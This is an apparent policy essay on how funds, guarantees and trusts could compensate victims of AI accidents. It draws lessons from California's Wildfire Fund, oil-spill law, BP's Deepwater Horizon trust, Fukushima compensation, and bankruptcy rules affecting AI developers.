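A surety bond works well as long as the surety does not fail at the same time as the company it covers. An AI developer and its guarantor could fail together, because the banks and investors that might guarantee the developer's reserve may also be financing its data centres. A regulator should check how much a guarantor would lose if AI companies in general ran into financial trouble, and limit how much of the industry any one guarantor can cover.

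An outside trust is the safest place for the money, but only if it holds the right assets. Short-term government bonds would be safer than shares. After a serious accident, investors would probably sell shares in every AI developer and chip maker, so a reserve invested in those companies would lose much of its value just when victims needed it. Index funds, which the nuclear rules allow as an exception, would also be risky because technology companies make up so much of the American stock market.

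### Who is paid before the victims?

If nobody has set money aside, victims are paid after secured lenders and share what is left with other creditors. Clean-up ranks somewhat above most unsecured debts. In one Texas case, a company had sold its valuable wells and tried to abandon the rest. The court found that its bankruptcy trustee had an "inescapable obligation" to plug the remaining wells, as DeSmog's *With Bankruptcies Mounting* reports. In effect, the trustee had to pay for the plugging before paying ordinary creditors.

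The trustee can do this only if money is left. Kelli Norfleet, a bankruptcy lawyer quoted in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland’s Water Reserve* (2026), said that there often isn't much left by the time a court considers environmental costs.

In a bankruptcy, the claims of people harmed by an AI model would probably rank below the cost of plugging an oil well. The trustee has to plug the well because it remains dangerous while the bankrupt company owns it, but once Halden's model is switched off, a hospital's claim is only for damage already done.

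Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases show how large the competing claims could be. They had risen slightly, to $900.9 billion, by its 10 November filing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About half is due by the end of 2030, and agreements without a fixed amount add another $150 billion to $175 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

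Anthropic could not avoid most of these payments by using fewer computers. An earlier, confidential version of the prospectus described at least $518 billion of spending with six partners. About 80% of it, or roughly $414 billion, either could not be cancelled or was owed regardless of use, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. That is about three times the company's cash and short-term investments at the end of September. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay Google the difference. But it can cancel most of its agreement with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, with 90 days' notice.

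In a bankruptcy, the suppliers could not necessarily claim the full amounts, because they would normally have to subtract whatever they could earn by renting the computers to somebody else. That income might cover most of what they were owed after an ordinary business failure, but very little after an accident that made customers abandon AI. The suppliers' claims would therefore be largest after the same accident that gave victims their claims.

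Some of the chips would not be available to victims either. In a $63 billion deal announced in October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. The chips belong to that company, so Anthropic's creditors could not sell them. If Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for less than 72.5% of the amount still owed, Broadcom will make up the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. This guarantee could cost Broadcom up to about $43 billion.

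The lenders in that deal negotiated a guarantee before lending. A hospital's future patients cannot negotiate one because nobody knows yet who they will be, so a law would have to require the security on their behalf.

The law would also need to protect money that a developer pays into its trust after an accident. American bankruptcy courts can reverse some payments that a failing company made in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy, to stop it from favouring certain creditors. If Halden had filed in November, its suppliers might have tried to recover the $50 million it paid into the trust in October, two months after the accident at the hospitals. Their case would have been much weaker if Halden had paid in the full $200 million before the launch.

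## Did funds for sudden disasters last, and did they make firms safer?

Wildfires, oil spills and nuclear accidents are rare and sudden, so they resemble AI accidents more than mine clean-ups do. California's power companies, America's oil industry and Japan's nuclear operators each had some money or guarantees in place before a very large disaster.

### California's fund for fires started by power lines

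California makes an electricity company pay for fires that its equipment starts, even if the company did nothing wrong. PG&E, the state's largest, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 after a series of fires, one of which killed 85 people in and around the town of Paradise. Rittiman (2022) reported in *PG&E quietly declared 'safe company' by Gov. Newsom's administration* that PG&E later paid survivors partly in its own shares, and that the survivors lost money as a result.

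In July 2019 the state created the Wildfire Fund to prevent a repeat. Its members are PG&E, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric, so it is the closest existing model for a fund shared by a few large AI developers. A company must cover the first $1 billion of a year's fire claims itself, usually through insurance, and the fund reimburses it for claims above that.

The fund was meant to cover about $21 billion of claims, according to the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), the state body that oversees it. The companies' shareholders contributed $7.5 billion at the start and add $300 million a year for ten years. Customers provide the rest through a charge on their bills, which raises about $900 million a year until 2036. The fund can borrow against future charges if it needs cash sooner.

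By the end of June 2026 the fund had received $9.6 billion from shareholders and $5.1 billion from customers. It had paid out only $1.13 billion and held about $15 billion, more than three-quarters of it in US government bonds.

### What a safety certificate is worth

After a fire, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company behaved as a reasonable utility would have, given what it knew at the time. If so, the company owes the fund nothing; otherwise, it must repay some or all of the money.

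A safety certificate makes this test much easier to pass, because the commission then presumes that the company acted reasonably unless somebody raises serious doubt. A company without a certificate has to prove it. The certificate also limits the repayment to 20% of the shareholders' investment in the company's power lines, unless the company consciously disregarded safety. For Edison the limit is $4.3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom's utilities commission moves to pass electricity rate hikes, other industry-friendly measures* (2026).

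If a fire caused $15 billion of claims, Edison would cover the first $1 billion and the fund would pay the other $14 billion. Even if the commission found that Edison had acted unreasonably, shareholders would repay less than a third of the fund's payment. If Edison expected a one-in-four chance of that finding, its expected repayment would be about $1.1 billion.

To get a certificate, which lasts a year, a company must be carrying out an approved fire-prevention plan, have a safety committee on its board and link executive pay to safety. A company can meet all these conditions even if its equipment has just started a fire. PG&E received a new certificate within about a month of investigators blaming it for the 2021 Dixie fire, which burned almost a million acres.

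The commission is now judging PG&E's conduct before the Dixie fire and the smaller Kincade fire of 2019, which together cost the company about $3.5 billion. CPUC's *New Filings* (2026) lists a proposed decision of 13 November that would let PG&E recover its costs. The proposal rejects consumer advocates' claims that the company was negligent, and the commissioners could approve it as early as December. If they do, according to Van Derbeken's *Ratepayers on the hook for $1.7 billion unpaid bill*, customers would owe $1.7 billion on top of what PG&E has taken from the fund.

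PG&E may well have acted reasonably. But a company deciding how much to spend on an old power line will consider how often the commission finds against utilities. In November, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies told clients that the commission was still "oriented toward protecting utilities from wildfire liabilities".

### The fire that could empty the fund

The Eaton fire, which broke out near Los Angeles on 7 January 2025, killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,400 buildings. Government investigators traced it to an Edison transmission line that the company had left in place but not used since 1971. Edison's chief executive had already told investors that "no other viable alternatives have appeared", according to Claims Journal's *Edison Says Its Equipment Likely Associated With 2025 LA Fire* (2026).

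The fund's $21 billion included money it had not yet collected, and its net assets were about $12 billion when the fire started. Estimates of the insured damage range from $7 billion to $22.8 billion. Insurers that have paid homeowners can claim the money back from Edison, and two of them have settled for an average of 55 cents on the dollar. If every insurer accepted that rate on an insured loss of $15.2 billion, one of the middle estimates, Edison would owe them about $8.4 billion. It would also owe money for uninsured homes, injuries and deaths. The fund's administrator can't yet tell whether claims from the fire will use up the fund.

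In September 2025, California legislators passed SB 254, co-written by Josh Becker, the state senator behind the proposal to reserve AI research for safety. At the time, it was still unclear whether the fund would have to pay for the Eaton fire, according to minutes of the California Catastrophe Response Council (2025). The law closed the original fund to new fires and created a second account of up to $18 billion for later ones. Customers and shareholders would each provide half, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

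The second account has been promised money but held none in June 2026. Shareholders would pay $300 million a year from 2029 to 2045, plus up to $3.9 billion if the account was about to run out, and customers would pay from 2036 to 2045. If the administrator doesn't activate the account by the end of 2028, it lapses. The law allows up to $9 billion of borrowing, according to the National Law Review, so some cash could arrive sooner. A study commissioned under the same law estimated that a fund would need $36 billion, twice the promised amount, to have a 75% chance of lasting 20 years.

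Another attempt at reform failed in 2026. The commission then called the whole liability system "not sustainable" (Taylor, *California regulator calls wildfire liability system 'not sustainable' after reform deal fails*). Edison's chief executive warned that a delay into 2027 would be costly (DiGangi, 2026, *Lack of wildfire reform is having 'dire and escalating impacts'*). The companies have an interest in saying so, because they want a law that reduces what their shareholders pay.

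Most survivors of the Eaton fire are still waiting for compensation. Edison opened a direct payment programme almost ten months after the fire. By 30 October 2026 it had paid more than $625 million to over 4,450 claimants, according to T&D World's *Eaton Fire Claims Reach Yearly High as SCE Deadline Nears* (2026). The fund had paid nothing for the fire by the end of June because Edison had not yet passed its first $1 billion in claims. Once Edison passes that threshold, the fund has agreed to advance it money every week so that a shortage of cash doesn't slow settlements.

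### Did certification change the companies' conduct?

California's power companies have insulated thousands of miles of line since 2019, and they cut off power in dangerous winds. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the certificate, because the state required fire-prevention plans before the fund existed, and PG&E was on criminal probation for a gas explosion. The 2019 law also made the companies spend $5 billion on fire safety without earning their usual profit on it, and SB 254 added $6 billion. These orders probably had more effect than a certificate that companies could renew by showing progress on a plan.

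There is also no good comparison group like the one Boomhower had in Texas, because all three large companies joined the fund within about a year and no similar company stayed out.

The Eaton fire is discouraging evidence, though it is only one case. Edison had renewed its certificate the month before, and the unused line was still standing. Edison's contributions to the fund also gave it no reason to remove the line, because the 2019 law fixed each company's share of the shareholder payments at 64.2% for PG&E, 31.5% for Edison and 4.3% for San Diego Gas & Electric. Edison owes $94.5 million a year however safe its lines are.

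### Oil tankers and a few cents a barrel

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which made shipowners strictly liable for spills up to a limit based on the ship's size. For a large tanker the limit was $1,200 per gross ton, or $120 million for a ship of 100,000 gross tons. The limit has since risen, and it doesn't apply if the owner was grossly negligent or caused the spill by breaking a federal safety rule.

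Most ships over 300 gross tons need a Coast Guard certificate showing that the owner or a guarantor can pay up to the liability limit. Unlike California's safety certificate, it is not evidence of good conduct. Victims can claim directly from the guarantor. The mutual insurers that cover most of the world's ships objected to direct claims and refused to act as guarantors, and shipowners warned that tankers might stop calling at American ports. Specialist guarantors entered the market before the December 1994 deadline for tankers, and oil shipments continued.

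This is an encouraging precedent for requiring AI developers to buy a guarantee that nobody yet sells. But the guarantors knew the most they could lose on each ship and had decades of records on spills.

The Act also relies on a federal fund, which pays when nobody can identify the polluter or when the damage exceeds the polluter's liability limit. At first, a tax of five cents on each barrel of oil financed the fund. The tax lapsed at the end of 1994, and Congress did not bring it back until April 2006. By 2003 the fund held less than the $1 billion it could then spend on one spill. The tax lapsed again for two months in 2018 and all of 2019, and the next extension ran only to the end of 2025. An AI levy with an expiry date would probably have similar gaps.

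Large tanker spills became much rarer after 1990. However, the same Act also phased out single-hull tankers, which leak more easily in an accident, so the decline doesn't show that financial certificates made owners more careful. The per-barrel tax could hardly have made them more careful either, because careless companies paid the same rate as careful ones.

### BP's $20 billion trust

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and oil from BP's well poured into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. Federal rules required offshore operators to prove that they could pay a set amount, which was at most $150 million. BP was liable for the full cost of the clean-up, but the law limited its liability for other damage, such as fishermen's lost income, to $75 million. This limit had the same exceptions as the one for tankers. BP said that it would pay all legitimate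 claims regardless of the limit.

On 16 June, while the well was still leaking, BP's leaders met President Obama at the White House and agreed to put $20 billion into a trust. No law required this, but the government had opened a criminal investigation, and BP needed its permission to keep drilling in American waters. Joe Barton, a Republican congressman, called the deal a "shakedown", then apologised.

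BP agreed to pay $3 billion in the third quarter of 2010, $2 billion in the fourth and $1.25 billion a quarter after that. This schedule would have filled the trust by the end of 2013, but BP finished a year early, helped by settlements with its partners in the well. BP pledged income from its other oilfields in the Gulf as security until the trust was full. This dealt with the weakness of Halden's instalments, because victims had a claim on that income before all the cash arrived.

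Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had run the compensation fund for victims of the 11 September attacks, took over claims handling from BP in August 2010. His office paid more than $6 billion to about 220,000 people and businesses before a court-supervised settlement replaced it in 2012. The trust also covered some government claims and coastal restoration, but BP had to pay its fines separately. The $20 billion did not cap what BP owed, and the company's total bill, including fines, reached about $65 billion, more than 400 times the largest sum that the offshore rules had required.

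The trust worked because BP could afford it. Its operations had generated about $28 billion in cash in 2009. It suspended its dividend for three quarters and sold tens of billions of dollars of assets, while customers around the world kept buying its oil. A small company that had drilled the same well would have gone bankrupt and been unable to pay the $20 billion it had promised.

Anthropic has enough cash to fill a trust of this size in a day. A developer with less cash would find it much harder to pay in instalments, as BP did. If the accident forced it to withdraw its main model, it would lose most of its income just as the first payment fell due, and it would have no oilfields to pledge as security. A law could let a regulator demand a similar trust after a serious incident, so that the White House would not have to negotiate one. But the trust would protect victims only if the developer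 could still afford to fund it.

### Fukushima

Japan's law on nuclear compensation puts no limit on what a reactor's operator owes, and victims don't have to prove fault. In 2011 it required operators to provide ¥120 billion (about $1.5 billion at the time) in financial security for each large site. Private insurers covered ordinary accidents but excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so operators paid the government a fee to cover those.

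In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. The government paid the ¥120 billion security to the plant's operator, TEPCO, that November. By the government's 2023 estimate, compensation alone will cost ¥9.2 trillion, so the security covered about 1.3% of it. The total cost, including decontaminating the land and dismantling the plant, comes to ¥23.4 trillion.

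TEPCO had net assets of only about ¥2.5 trillion before the Fukushima accident. In August 2011 Japan's parliament created a public body to help the company keep paying victims. The government gives this body special bonds, and the body cashes them and passes the money to TEPCO. TEPCO doesn't record the money as a loan, but the nuclear industry has to repay the government over several decades, without interest.

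All of Japan's nuclear operators contribute, including those that had nothing to do with the accident. Their regular payments soon reached about ¥163 billion a year, of which TEPCO owed roughly a third. At that rate, the payments would take 56 years to reach ¥9.2 trillion, so TEPCO must also make extra payments from its profits, and the government has added a charge for using the electricity grid. The operators could pass their regular contributions on to customers, so households in Osaka have helped pay for an accident at a Tokyo company's plant.

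American reactor owners accepted a similar duty under the Price-Anderson Act before any large accident. Japan had to design its version in five months, while evacuees were living in temporary housing. It could do so partly because the other operators were regional monopolies that could not easily leave. AI developers could threaten to stop selling in a country that charged them for a rival's accident, so a law that relied on their contributions would have to secure those contributions before an accident happened.

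Japan revised its compensation law in 2018 but left the required security at ¥120 billion.

### Were the companies careful, or just covered?

The table compares what each company had to have in place with what happened.

| | Eaton fire | Deepwater Horizon | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required beforehand | First $1 billion from Edison, then a shared fund with about $12 billion in hand | Proof of at most $150 million | ¥120 billion for the site |
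| Loss | Not yet known; estimates of insured damage run from $7 billion to $22.8 billion | About $65 billion for BP, including fines | ¥9.2 trillion of compensation, or ¥23.4 trillion in all |
| Who paid the difference | Not yet settled | BP, with help from its partners | The government at first, then TEPCO, other operators and electricity customers |
| Time to payment | Edison's programme opened after almost ten months; the fund had paid nothing after almost 18 | BP paid its first claims within weeks | TEPCO made provisional payments to evacuees after about six weeks |

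The scheme with the most money set aside was the slowest to pay. BP and TEPCO paid quickly because it was clear whose well and whose reactors had failed, while investigators were still studying the cause of the Eaton fire 18 months later. Many AI accidents will also have causes that take a long time to establish, so a reserve for them would need a rule for paying victims before the cause is settled, such as the early release of 10% of Halden's trust.

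Consumer groups say California's fund protects careless companies, and the companies say they operate safely, but neither claim is evidence of whether the fund changed their behaviour. The oil and nuclear schemes don't provide much evidence either, because large accidents are too rare to compare their numbers before and after a rule. The Texas study is still better evidence. Safer drillers paid lower premiums there, whereas California's fixed shares, the tax on oil and Japan's flat ¥120 billion did not reward safety.

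The prospect of large losses was not enough to prevent disasters. BP stood to lose tens of billions of dollars from a blowout, yet investigators found serious management failures at BP and its contractors. TEPCO's liability had no legal limit. In 2008 its own engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant, but the company asked for further study instead of building a higher wall. Courts have disagreed about whether this was careless. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered former executives to pay the company ¥13 trillion, but a higher court reversed the order in 2025 because it did not think they could have foreseen the danger clearly enough.

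Both cases are consistent with the judgment-proof problem, since TEPCO could never have paid for more than a fraction of the damage. They also suggest that managers give too little weight to disasters they have never seen, which a larger reserve would not correct. An inspector with the power to make TEPCO build the wall would have done more good than another ¥120 billion of financial security.

A safety certificate could entitle an AI developer to a smaller reserve, provided the certificate did not also limit repayment, as California's does. If Halden earns a certificate and then carelessly causes a $10 billion accident, it should still owe the full $10 billion. A limit like California's could excuse Halden from most of that bill, and the amount excused would grow with the size of the accident.
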